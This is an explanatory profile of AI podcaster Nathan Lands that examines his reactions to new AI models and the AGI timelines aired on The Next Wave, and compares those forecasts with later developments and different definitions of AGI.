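# Nathan Lands on AGI Timelines and AGI Hype

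## Who Nathan Lands is and where his views on AGI are recorded

Nathan Lands is a technology entrepreneur who founded Lore, an AI media business with a weekly newsletter. From April 2024 he also co-hosted *The Next Wave*, a podcast about AI for business people, with Matt Wolfe, who runs a directory of AI tools. Lands comments on new AI models, the companies that make them and, occasionally, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. His published biographies mention no AI research, so he speaks about AGI as a founder and investor who follows the industry.

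His career began in games. In *Meet Your New Chief AI Officer*, the announcement that launched the podcast, HubSpot says he started working in virtual goods (items that players buy inside a game) in 1999 and in cryptocurrency in 2011, and that he co-founded GameStreamer, which raised $10 million. Lands gives a slightly different account in *Nathan Lands*, his profile on Intro, a marketplace for paid advice calls. He says there that he raised over $10 million across several startups and that a private equity buyer acquired GameStreamer.

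He then founded Gamify, named after the practice of using points, badges and other game mechanics outside games. Lands writes on Intro that he sold both Gamify and its sister site, Gamification.org, to Badgeville. Mergr's *Badgeville Acquires Gamification.org* records only the sale of the site, a wiki that Badgeville bought from Gamify in June 2012. The discrepancy is small and may mean nothing, but the Intro profile is sales copy, and its larger claims, such as that Lands coined the word "Gamify", rest on his word.

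Lands's next company was Blockai, which started in 2015 as a would-be "Netscape for Bitcoin" and changed course within about a year. CoinDesk's *Blockai Raises $547k for Blockchain Digital Rights Platform* covered its relaunch in March 2016, with Lands as chief executive, as a service for artists to claim copyright in their images through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. By May 2017 the company had been renamed Binded and Lands still ran it, as Imaging Resource's *Putting power in the hands of photographers* (2017) reported.

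In 2024, HubSpot described Lore, Lands's AI venture, as an AI holding company. Lands now describes it as a media and venture platform with more than 34,000 newsletter subscribers. SeekTool's directory entry *What is Lore Brief?* gives a similar figure and calls the readers "techno-optimists". The weekly newsletter has short items on AI developments, and the Lore site has rankings of AI tools and an index of AI companies. Lands also posts on X under his own name.

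### The Next Wave and the people it is for

HubSpot sells marketing and sales software, mostly to growing businesses. HubSpot Media opened the podcast feed on 29 March 2024, and the first episode, an interview with Aravind Srinivas of the AI search company Perplexity, followed in April. HubSpot promoted the show to business leaders as a "Chief AI Officer", promising weekly episodes of 40 minutes or less with practical advice on using AI to grow. In the announcement, Lands said AI has "the potential to revolutionize every aspect of your business". Because the quote was written to promote the launch, it is better evidence of how the show was marketed than of what Lands expects from AGI.

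The show is also marketing for HubSpot, which produces it. A senior marketing manager oversees the company's podcast network, according to a short undated profile in the Los Angeles Times, *Alanah Joseph*. On the show's Apple Podcasts page from the summer of 2024, HubSpot Podcast Network's *The Next Wave*, HubSpot advertised its "AI-Powered Customer Platform" under two of the six most recent episodes. The programme is mostly about products and business news, and AGI is an occasional subject. The six episodes cover search rankings, a California AI bill, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, video generators, coding jobs, and Apple's deal with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

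This background is relevant to hype, meaning claims about AI that go beyond the evidence, especially when they help to sell a product or raise money. People who come to a podcast to learn how to use AI presumably want to hear that it is worth using. On Intro, Lands also lists himself as an angel investor and a venture partner at SparkLabs Global, where he supports a Saudi-based AI fund, and he charges $250 for a 15-minute call. All of this gives him reasons to be enthusiastic, but his enthusiasm may still be sincere and his judgment sound, since someone who already believed that AI would change business might well choose this work. One listener complained in a 2024 review that Lands excused everything OpenAI did, but that complaint needs checking against what he actually said.

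### What the terms mean

The working definition of AGI above is fairly loose, and stricter ones exist. OpenAI's charter, the company's published statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. Besides breadth, this definition requires that a system work largely on its own and outperform people, while the looser one requires only that it match them.

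In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, Bergmann and Downie (2024) define AGI even more strictly, as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task". They add that academics have not agreed on what would qualify.

Suppose a model does 80 out of 100 ordinary office tasks better than a trained employee. It loses track of long jobs, so somebody has to check each stage, and it learns an unfamiliar board game more slowly than a ten-year-old. The model is AGI under the loose definition, because it can do most intellectual work as well as people. It is not AGI under OpenAI's charter, because it isn't highly autonomous. Physical work is a further problem under the charter, since much economically valuable work is physical and the model does none of it. Its slowness in learning the board game is enough to rule it out under Bergmann and Downie's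 definition.

The same choice of definition affects an AGI timeline, which is an estimate of when AGI will exist. Two people could agree on everything the office model can do, yet one would say AGI had arrived while the other still expected to wait years. People seldom define the term in conversation, so a year mentioned on a podcast is hard to check later unless the context makes the meaning clear. A loose definition also makes it easier for a company to announce that it has achieved AGI.

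Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a much higher standard. It means AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, and the office model is nowhere near it. Company language can blur this distinction. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which could describe a system slightly better than an average person or one far beyond any expert. A forecast could be right for the first kind of system but wrong by a decade for the second.

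Discussions of AGI dates from late 2024 onwards often refer to reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are early examples. OpenAI later combined quick and slow answering in a single product, which *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes as a system that knows when to respond quickly and when to "think longer". Reasoning models matter for timeline estimates because they let developers improve results by using more computation on each answer, as well as by building larger models.

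### The record and how far to trust it

The evidence of Lands's views in 2023 comes from Lore's newsletter and his posts on X. From April 2024, it is mostly spoken. Lands and Wolfe hosted together at first, and HubSpot names both in the notes for each of the six episodes on the 2024 Apple page.

Play Podcasts' *The Next Wave*, a later listing, gives the notes for twenty episodes from 4 November 2025 to 25 March 2026. Lands hosts only three, all without Wolfe. On 12 November he interviewed Evan Conrad, whose company SF Compute runs a market in computing power, about AI data centres and whether the spending on them is a bubble. On 2 December he talked to Raiza Martin, one of the creators of Google's NotebookLM, about an app that makes personalised audio. On 30 December he recorded alone, showing how he uses ChatGPT in building Lore. This is the last dated episode in the listing that names him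 as a host. Other presenters host all twelve of the 2026 episodes, although HubSpot's general description of the show still includes the words "Join Matt Wolfe and Nathan Lands".

That description can mislead anyone searching for Lands's view of AGI. The first episode in the listing has "AGI by 2028" in its title, and a search for the show will turn it up beside his name, but Wolfe recorded it without him, with Matthew Berman, another AI commentator. The notes for two more of the twenty episodes, both from February 2026, mention AGI, and Lands is absent from those as well. The three episodes he does appear in may touch on AGI, but HubSpot's notes for them don't list it. The useful evidence on Lands and AGI is therefore older, from 2023 to early 2025.

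Episode notes contain the publisher's short summary of an episode and a time-stamped list of topics. They are decent evidence of the date, participants and subjects, but weak evidence of who believed what, even when Lands took part. In its notes for a mid-2024 episode, HubSpot attributes to "Matt and Nathan" a prediction of significant advances in AI-made multiplayer games within six to twelve months. Both may have made that prediction, or one may have made it while the other let it pass or attached a condition that the summary left out. The recording or a transcript with the speakers marked would show which.

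Guests make it even harder to tell which views are Lands's own. The notes for the Martin episode include, without attribution, the idea that the next breakthrough will have more to do with fitting AI into people's routines than with making it "smarter". If that were Lands's opinion, it would be a real qualification of any excitement about AGI. But the guest's company makes an AI app for daily routines, so one would expect the guest to hold this view too.

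The content of a remark sometimes suggests who said it. The topic list for an episode on coding jobs includes the entry "Startup pivoted towards copyright, government unwilling to change". Given the history of Blockai, this is very probably Lands talking about his own company. That inference depends on autobiographical detail, which a remark about when AGI will arrive does not provide.

The notes also contain mistakes. Under the Conrad interview, the link for Conrad's X account leads to Lands's. A March 2026 topic list gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as "Gemini 3.1 Flashlight", which looks like an uncorrected transcription error. Similar errors could change a year or drop a "not".

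It is sensible to credit Lands with a view only where a transcript, a recording or one of his own posts shows him expressing it. The notes to a joint episode can establish only that the hosts discussed AGI on a certain date. Notes to a solo episode are slightly better evidence of his views because there is only one possible speaker, but HubSpot still wrote them.

Nathan Lands can also be confused with Nathan Labenz and Nathan Lambert, who both talk about AI progress publicly and at length. Labenz founded the video company Waymark and hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, according to the podcast's *Nathan Labenz*. Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects. A quotation about AGI credited only to "Nathan", or to an AI podcaster of that name, could belong to any of the three.

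## How Lands reacted to new models and to OpenAI's promises

Most of the evidence on Lands's reactions comes from 2024 and early 2025, but the most useful source is a later conversation. In September 2025, at HubSpot's Inbound conference in San Francisco, he interviewed Matan Grinberg, co-founder of Factory, which sells AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) for writing software. The episode came out on 14 October. HubSpot's transcript is machine-made and has no speaker labels, but only two people are talking, and Lands is usually easy to identify because he asks the questions and mentions his co-host, his producer and his old posts. He gives his opinion of GPT-5 and recalls his first reaction to o1. For earlier releases there is little besides episode notes.

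The biggest gap in the record is Lands's reaction to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a year before the podcast started. No newsletter item or X post about it from that time has surfaced. He told Grinberg that he used to be "one of the guys" posting that a model was basically AGI, and that people called him insane. He didn't date those posts, which could have been about GPT-4, o1, or both.

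Lands defended the claim by saying that people in Silicon Valley five years earlier would have called such models AGI, or close to it. He said AGI doesn't have to mean human level at everything, and that the models are already better than humans at many things. This sets a lower bar than even the loose definition, which requires a model to do most intellectual work. A model can beat people at hundreds of tasks, from translation to summarising contracts, and still be unable to do most jobs. Lands added that he was posting the claim less often, though he seems to have tired of the argument rather than changed his mind.

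### GPT-4o, the search rumour and an angry listener

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech together, on 13 May 2024. Ten days later Lands and Wolfe released a bonus episode about it, and HubSpot called the voice features "groundbreaking" in the notes. Those features were still mostly a demonstration. People could type to GPT-4o straight away, but most paying customers didn't get the new voice mode until September. The hosts were reacting both to a model people could already use and to features OpenAI had only promised, and HubSpot didn't distinguish between the two in the notes.

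In the same weeks there were rumours that OpenAI was about to launch a search engine. The only account of what Lands said about them is from the anonymous listener who accused him of excusing everything OpenAI did, in a review posted on the show's Apple Podcasts page in June or July 2024. The listener, who calls Lands "such an OpenAI fanboy", says he gushed about OpenAI search while it was a rumour, moved on to how great GPT-5 would be when no search product appeared, and never mentioned search again. The listener also says Lands dismissed OpenAI's critics as jealous or hurt, and gives one dated example. On 11 June 2024, according to the review, Lands discussed a former OpenAI board member who had spoken out about the firing of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and asked what in her background had qualified her to be on the board at all.

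This is one person's memory, but it is specific enough to check. An episode came out on 11 June, with Matthew Berman as the guest. No board member appears in HubSpot's topic list, but an entry at about 34 minutes is about Altman playing down a release "intended for feedback" and denying bad intent. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman in November 2023, had recently said on TED's AI podcast that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research preview to gather feedback, so the entry reads like Altman's side of that dispute.

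Toner wasn't the only former director criticising the company. Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* links to an Economist article of 26 May 2024 in which former board members argued that AI firms must not govern themselves. She is still the most likely target, though, and the question about her background was easy to answer because she worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. If Lands did ask it, it was a poor reply to her charge, because a director's qualifications matter to how OpenAI chose its board but have no bearing on whether Altman kept the board informed.

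The same topic list includes doubts about OpenAI's long-term future, models becoming commodities, and the competition ahead of the company, so the show did air criticism of OpenAI that day. That criticism may well have come from Berman, in which case it is stronger evidence that the show was willing to criticize OpenAI than that Lands was.

The complaint about search is weaker. On 28 May the hosts spent a whole episode, "Why Google Search Isn't Going Anywhere Anytime Soon", on whether generative AI threatened Google, although the notes don't mention OpenAI's rumoured product. The products Lands was excited about also did eventually arrive. OpenAI announced a search prototype in July 2024 and added search to ChatGPT that October, about five months late. GPT-5 followed in August 2025, more than a year after the review. But the later releases don't address the listener's real grievance, that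 Lands changed the subject when the rumour failed instead of admitting he had been too credulous.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's delays

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the hosts covered it on 9 July in an episode subtitled "Is OpenAI Falling Behind?" The first topics listed are practical uses that listeners could have tried that day, such as editing, trying out code in a sidebar and reworking existing code. The next entry describes OpenAI's delayed rollout as an opportunity for competitors but doesn't name the product. The most likely candidate is the GPT-4o voice mode, which OpenAI had postponed two weeks earlier. Another is Sora, a video generator that OpenAI had shown in February and still hadn't released.

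The angry review may be older than this episode, so the listener wasn't necessarily ignoring it. Even so, the hosts were evidently willing to discuss OpenAI's failure to ship. In August they made an episode about how they work, and according to HubSpot's notes, they use Claude to write content and draft documents.

With Sora, at least, the hosts went back to a product they had looked forward to and compared it with its rivals. An episode from early that summer lists it as the most anticipated AI video tool, before the public could use it. In late December, after its release, Lands and Wolfe ranked 13 video tools with another commentator, Tim Simmons. They left Sora in the top tier and put Google's Veo there too.

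### What Lands saw in o1

Lands reacted most warmly to o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. An ordinary language model starts writing its answer immediately, so an early mistake tends to spoil the rest. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1 reason first, according to the podcast SuperDataScience. Roughly, the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens the habits that led to good answers. When asked a question, o1 writes out its reasoning in a private chain of thought before replying.

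At an event that October, OpenAI's staff said this lets the model explore different approaches before it reaches a solution. They showed better results on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The extra working takes time and computing power, so o1 could seem slow and no better than its predecessors on easy questions.

Lands told Grinberg that he was recording live with Wolfe in Boston when o1 came out, and that his response was "this is huge". He thought OpenAI had opened up a new paradigm in which a model would keep getting smarter as you used more computing power for its reasoning. He said other people noticed only that it took longer and gave slightly better answers. He concluded that most people can't recognise how much the models are improving.

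Lands told this story a year later, after reasoning models had already succeeded, so hindsight may have sharpened it. A HubSpot episode from nearer the time, *You’re Using the Smartest GPT Model Wrong (GPT o1 Full Tutorial)*, gives it some support. The January 2025 episode credited Lands by name with using o1 Pro, the most expensive version, to build a game from scratch, and its first topic, "Model Perception Disconnect", sounds like the same complaint about people missing the point. He was right about the main thing, as Google, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek all released reasoning models of their own within six months of the o1 preview.

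Most listeners may not have needed o1 Pro. It cost $200 a month, and most respondents to an early poll in Zvi Mowshowitz's *o1 Turns Pro* said it mostly wasn't worth the price. Altman said the free or $20 version would be best for almost everyone, though Mowshowitz suspected he was underselling o1 Pro. People with hard programming problems may well have been using the model wrongly, as the episode's title suggested, but those who wanted help with emails could reasonably ignore it.

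Lands also made a forecast about prices based on o1. He said he had predicted in 2024 that the best model would not keep getting cheaper, because he saw no obvious reason why the smartest model should cost $100 rather than $100,000. Grinberg replied that older models do get cheaper, while the price of the best one stays roughly flat. If Grinberg is right, Lands was correct that the best model wouldn't get cheaper as older ones did, but the steep price rise he thought possible hadn't happened.

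### DeepSeek, GPT-4.5 and waiting for the next model

On 4 February 2025 the hosts released an episode called "Is Deepseek Worth the Hype?" DeepSeek had attracted enormous attention with R1, a reasoning model that it had trained cheaply, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen sharply. The hosts tried R1, and HubSpot's topics for the episode include "Mismatch Between Hype and Reality" and "Endless Logic Problem Loop". Running the model is a sensible way to test hype, but DeepSeek is a competitor to OpenAI, so the episode doesn't show whether Lands would be equally strict with OpenAI. Lands told Grinberg that he had bought Nvidia shares around 2015 and wished he had bought more, but he didn't say whether he still owned them.

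A month later the hosts and Berman compared the new models Grok 3 from Elon Musk's xAI, Claude 3.7 from Anthropic, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. The topic list for the 4 March episode includes praise for Claude 3.7's coding and a complaint that it had become worse at chat, but no specific praise for GPT-4.5. The entry that most concerns OpenAI is "Excited for GPT-5 Launch", about a model that didn't exist yet. This is close to the angry listener's description of attention moving from OpenAI's current product to its next one. However, it isn't clear from the notes which of the three speakers was excited.

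### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people were disappointed. A week later, IBM's *Perplexity’s bid for Chrome, Grok Imagine and GPT-5 check-in* discussed sceptics' view that the model hadn't lived up to the hype, and whether AI development was reaching a plateau. Masters of Scale's *Does OpenAI’s new model deliver on the hype?* covered why claims about AGI still went beyond the science. In an episode of *The Next Wave* recorded without Lands, Wolfe recalled that most active users had been "really bummed", partly because they missed the previous model's personality.

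Lands thought GPT-5 was "pretty impressive". About a month after its release, when he had had time to use it, he told Grinberg that it wasn't revolutionary but was "a great step forward", and that models just keep getting better. He had heard people say that AI had hit a wall and that another "AI winter", a period when interest and funding decline, was coming, but he plainly disagreed. His comments on GPT-5 are the clearest verdict on a model that we have from him.

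Grinberg said people were disappointed because non-experts can't see the improvement. Most people can quickly tell a school pupil's knowledge of biology from a graduate's, he said, but they would need much longer to tell a postdoctoral researcher's from a professor's. Lands agreed and offered o1 as another example. This argument could be used to excuse any disappointing model, because any user who sees no progress can be dismissed as not expert enough. But Grinberg did suggest where to look for the difference, for instance in whether a model can work with hundreds of files without forgetting some of them. Factory had tested GPT-5 before its release and then made it the default model on its self-service plan.

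The argument also understates OpenAI's role in inflating expectations. Altman had introduced GPT-5 as being like an expert with a PhD in any subject, but neither man mentioned this when they discussed why people were disappointed.

Lands was much less loyal to OpenAI when discussing its prospects than the 2024 review would suggest. He said the surprise of the next three years could be that xAI and Google come out ahead, because they have more computing power and more real-world data, which he expected to matter for robotics. He added that Musk might use Tesla's batteries to get around shortages of electrical equipment. Lands knew about those shortages because he was looking into building a data centre with partners, which would give him another reason to want demand for AI to grow. He had paid for the top plans from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, at $200 to $250 a month each, but was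 tired of switching and thought he might stay with OpenAI. Judging by these comments, he could accept criticism of the company, though he may have been more protective of it in June 2024.

### Working tools and future ones

In the Grinberg interview, Lands separates the models he uses from the ones he expects. He judges GPT-5 as a paying user, and he hedges his guess about xAI and Google with "might" and "could". He is less careful about how much a working tool can already do. Introducing Grinberg, he reminded listeners that Grinberg had once shown on the programme how to clone DocuSign, the electronic signature service, in twenty minutes. Moments later he recalled viewers asking whether they had really cloned all of it, and conceded that they had cloned only one part. HubSpot titled that May 2025 episode "This AI Tool Can Build Any SaaS App in Minutes" (SaaS is software sold online by subscription).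 According to Lands, it had about 67,000 views, the most of any episode of the show.

Lands did bring up a recent MIT study that found about 95% of companies' AI pilot projects were failing, and he told Grinberg that some people saw this as proof that AI was overhyped. Grinberg said companies had been measuring the wrong things, such as how many lines of code a tool produced. Lands didn't press him on whether better measurements would have made the projects look more successful. Lands said the study had made him think of Factory, because it works closely with large companies to help them get results from its tools.

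## The AGI dates discussed in November 2024 and January 2025, and what happened

Lands and Wolfe discussed dates for AGI in two episodes. In the first, released on 26 November 2024, they talked about what Donald Trump's return to the presidency would mean for AI, and spent about a quarter of an hour on AGI. In the second, released on 7 January 2025, they made predictions for the year ahead. HubSpot's topic list for the first episode includes "AGI expected around 2025-2027", and the list for the second includes "Basic AGI emerging by 2025". Neither list names the speaker, and no transcript of either episode has turned up, so there is no good reason to attribute either date to Lands. The dates are still worth checking, because he took part in both conversations and nothing else on record comes closer to an AGI forecast from him.

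### Altman's answer about 2025

The topics The Next Wave listed for November include "Sam Altman expects AGI by 2025, despite skepticism". This almost certainly refers to Altman's interview earlier that month with Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator. Tan asked what he was excited about in 2025. Altman answered "AGI", then said he was more excited about the child he was expecting. It was a quick answer to a light question, and he may only have meant that he looked forward to another year of work on AGI. He had also told Tan that OpenAI basically knew what to do to build AGI, but that it would be hard and take a while.

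Altman gave a later, more considered date in a Bloomberg interview published in early January 2025, saying AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. At about the same time, the AI Explained podcast episode *OpenAI Backtracks on Superintelligence + Altman Brings His Timeline Forward* described him as unexpectedly moving his date closer, which suggests he had not already forecast AGI for 2025.

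Altman did feed the excitement, though. In a January 2025 blog post, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Forbes shortened this to the headline "We Know How To Build AGI". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites that headline in criticizing how AGI talk adds a "veneer of inevitability" to discussions of AI. Two weeks after the post, Altman complained that hype on Twitter was out of control and said that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month.

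The range of 2025 to 2027 may combine dates from Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. HubSpot's links for the episode include Amodei, who had told the podcaster Lex Fridman two weeks earlier that simply extending the trend would give 2026 or 2027. He hedged this, and was still hedging in January, when he told the Wall Street Journal, "I don't know if it'll be 2027", in remarks quoted by AEI, though he didn't expect AI that beats people at almost everything to take much longer. If the hosts were reporting what Altman and Amodei expected, the entry is weak evidence of what either host believed.

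Forecasters outside the companies gave much later dates. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cited one survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of AI automating all human jobs by 2116, and another in which the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of predicting events) gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2081. The commenter also complained that Amodei had said "2-3 years" in 2023 and again 20 months later. That complaint is fair, but the surveys are a poor comparison because automating every job, including plumbing and nursing, is a much higher standard than AGI, and the superforecasters answered in 2022, before ChatGPT.

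The same entry in the November list ends with "training slowing". That month several news organisations reported that AI companies were getting smaller gains from scaling, or training bigger models with more data and computing power. The panel on IBM's *Scaling AI, agent-led future and race to AGI* discussed whether 2024 was the year scaling "officially breaks". Without another source of progress, a slowdown would seem to rule out AGI within a year or two. The obvious alternative was the method used by o1, which HubSpot also mentions in its summary of the episode. o1 improved by using more computing power on each answer, so someone who thought training was slowing could still have expected AGI by 2027.

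### Models that don't learn on the job

Another entry in the November list, "AI models don't learn in real-time conversations", points to a better reason for doubting the early dates. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model can use whatever is in the current conversation, and some products save notes for later ones, but ordinary use doesn't change the weights.

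Suppose an accountancy firm hires a trainee and starts using an AI model on the same day, and the model has far more tax knowledge built in. A manager corrects each of them 20 times in the first week. Six months later, the trainee has absorbed hundreds of corrections and learned which client's invoices always contain the same error and which partner hates email. The model has only what somebody wrote down and gave it. Most of what the trainee learned never gets written down, because nobody thinks of it as information. The model could score higher in every exam and still be less useful than the trainee by the end of the year.

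If most intellectual jobs are like this, better reasoning won't be enough for AGI even under the loose definition. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in the summer of 2025, and Torenberg, Smith and Patel (2025) made what models still lack a main topic of their discussion of how close AGI was. The reply is that good notes can replace a lot of learning. A model that can read a whole year of emails before each task may not need to remember them, and developers can train new versions every few months. How much learning notes can replace depends on how much of a job people can write down.

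According to the Apple Podcasts notes for his December 2025 solo episode, Lands himself gives ChatGPT files, meeting notes, diagrams and financial models as context so it can advise him on Lore. He evidently finds the results useful, but he is doing by hand some of what an employee would do unprompted. The notes also list "AI Limitations in Financial Modeling" as a topic.

### From AGI to superintelligence

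HubSpot summarised the next stage of the November conversation as "AGI leads to ASI due to intelligence". The usual argument is that an AI that can do most intellectual work can presumably do AI research. Unlike a human researcher, it can be copied, and a company with enough computers can run thousands of copies at once. Those copies design an AI that is better at AI research, which designs a better one still, and so on until the result is far more capable than the best people.

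This argument was already familiar from a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published in June 2024. It predicted that automated researchers could compress a decade of progress into a year or less. In *Feeling the AGI with Flo Crivello*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz discusses the essay with Crivello, the founder of Lindy AI, which makes AI agents. Crivello was also a guest of Nathan Lands a year later, so the two Nathans are easy to confuse here.

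The weakest step in the argument is from more researchers to faster progress, because thinking is only part of AI research. A project might take 100 days, with 40 spent thinking and writing code and 60 spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI did the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project would take 64 days. Even if that work took no time, the project would still take 60. To go much faster, the company would need more chips, or researchers good enough to get the same answer from fewer experiments. The second is possible, and it is the best reply to the objection, but the AI's intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also question the idea of a "single AGI" that changes everything in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, and put more weight on economic forces and many separate AI systems.

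Whether ASI would follow AGI also depends on how AGI is defined. A model could easily meet the low standard that Lands defended to Grinberg and still be hopeless at AI research, which would leave no reason to expect ASI to follow. The argument works only if the definition of AGI includes doing research well, and that makes an early date harder to defend.

### "Basic AGI" and the excitement over o3

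The January episode came out 18 days after OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. The Next Wave's *AI Predictions That Will Completely Change Life In 2025* (2025) opens its topic list with "Basic AGI emerging by 2025, transforming tasks". The year had already begun, so "by 2025" must mean either that basic AGI would emerge during 2025 or that it was just arriving. HubSpot doesn't define "basic", but its summary of the episode describes AI tools handling routine tasks and freeing people for creative work. The term therefore most likely means a system that can take over a lot of everyday office work but can't match people at every part of it.

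Lands's biography helps with two other entries. One concerns a top player of the online game EverQuest who made money by running several characters at once. EverQuest came out in 1999, the year Lands started working in virtual goods, so that is probably his story. The other is "Japan remains important; major progress expected 2025". Lands has a connection with Japan. In HubSpot's transcript of a later episode, he recalls discussing the idea for the podcast on a walk "here in Kyoto". If this entry is also his, he made a safe and correct prediction of major progress in 2025, but that doesn't mean he expected AGI.

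Whoever said "basic AGI" had some striking new evidence in o3's scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that changes the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. Memorised facts are little help. François Chollet, who created the test, said in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024) that models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. o3 scored 75.7% within the competition's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before" in OpenAI's GPT models.

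Most of the extra computing power went on repeated attempts. o3 tried each puzzle six times in the cheaper run and 1,024 times in the expensive one before settling on an answer. The cheaper run cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles and got 82.8% of them right, according to *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024). That is about $17 a puzzle. OpenAI didn't disclose the price of the expensive run, which scored 91.5%, but if cost rose in line with computing power, it was nearly $2,900 a puzzle, or over $1.1 million in total, for a gain of under nine percentage points. The hosts noticed the problem, since the topic list includes both "Improved AI reasoning entails significant cost challenges" and "More compute increases performance and intelligence".

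OpenAI also announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The previous best was about 2%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and, as became known in January, had access to most of the problems and solutions. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, tested it in April.

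The public version was also a different model from the one OpenAI had demonstrated in December. It did worse on ARC-AGI, scoring 53% at its medium setting, but it was cheap enough to include in the $20 ChatGPT subscription. The January list includes the topic "o3 agents may eventually benefit regular users", and subscribers got o3 just over three months later.

None of this made o3 an AGI, as Chollet himself said in December. He pointed out that it still failed some very easy puzzles. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI AMA*, recorded around the time of the announcement, Labenz said that reasoning models were "still weird" and that toy examples could expose their bad reasoning. The jump in scores was a good reason to predict an earlier date for AGI, but much weaker evidence that AGI was only 12 months away.

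### How the dates turned out

AGI did not arrive in 2025, even under the loose definition. At the end of the year, models were excellent at some intellectual work, especially programming, but still needed close supervision in many ordinary jobs. Under Bergmann and Downie's stricter definition, the prediction was wrong by a wide margin.

A few people did think AGI had arrived. The economist Tyler Cowen called o3 AGI when OpenAI released it in April 2025, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is o3 AGI?*, though Labenz, the host, found the model "powerful but confusing". That same month, o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The average person scores 60%. At its highest setting, o3 timed out or failed to respond on most of the puzzles. Later models have overtaken the average person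 on this test too, but in 2025 o3's score was enough to rule out AGI under the strict definition.

Other predictions for 2025 did badly too. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) judged that three of them had not come true: Elon Musk's that chatbots would become smarter than humans, Altman's that fully autonomous AIs would enter the workforce, and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of all code. This is a little harsh on Altman, who had written only that the first agents "may" join the workforce, and businesses were paying for coding agents by then.

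"Basic AGI" holds up better as a prediction if it meant AI that takes over many routine tasks. By the end of 2025, people were using AI agents to write software, sort email and summarise meetings. But that reading weakens the term so much that a prediction of very useful office software, with no mention of AGI, would have been just as accurate.

The range of 2025 to 2027 is harder to judge, partly because it still has a year to run. According to the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026), short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after o1 and o3, but in the second half of the year forecasts moved even later than they had been before reasoning models existed. The January episode came during the optimistic phase. After GPT-5 disappointed people that August, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, suggested that the idea of imminent AGI had been disproved. *Yes, AI Continues to Make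 Rapid Progress* replied that one underwhelming model did not disprove it. It also quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who still thought it would be possible to build "powerful AI" by the end of 2026 and to run many copies in 2027, though the post called that timetable too fast.

Opinion then swung back. In a July 2026 follow-up, Wiblin recounted that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, had called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Wiblin found the new evidence of acceleration impressive but less decisive than it looked, and said models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

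By August 2026, OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, was arguing that society may have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it, because people adapt so quickly to new abilities (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam*). That conclusion is no longer silly, though OpenAI benefits from it. Under the loose definition, the case for AGI by the end of 2027 is now strong, and some would say AGI has already arrived. Under the strict definition, the gaps that Wiblin describes are enough to rule it out for now. The hosts' range therefore began too early, but its later end may well prove right, which is a better result than the surveys with dates late in the century are likely to get.

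### What Lands said about dates afterwards

Lands doesn't seem to have revised an AGI date in public after January 2025, or to have clearly stated one. The next episode, about the CES technology show, has the topic "Hopes for AGI, aiming next for ASI". That closely resembles Altman's statement in a January blog post that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence, so the hosts may have been discussing OpenAI's plans rather than their own hopes.

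AI agents were the main subject of several episodes that Lands hosted alone that summer. On 24 June he interviewed Crivello, and the topics listed on Apple Podcasts include "The Unknowable Future Beyond Singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. The list has no year for it. In HubSpot's summary, the thoughts on the future of work are Crivello's. Two weeks later Lands talked to John Rush, a founder who said AI agents did 80% of the work in his business and would soon do all of it. They also discussed how a lack of infrastructure was holding AI back. The only episode that June with AGI in its summary was Wolfe's interview with the head of Lovable, an app-building company.

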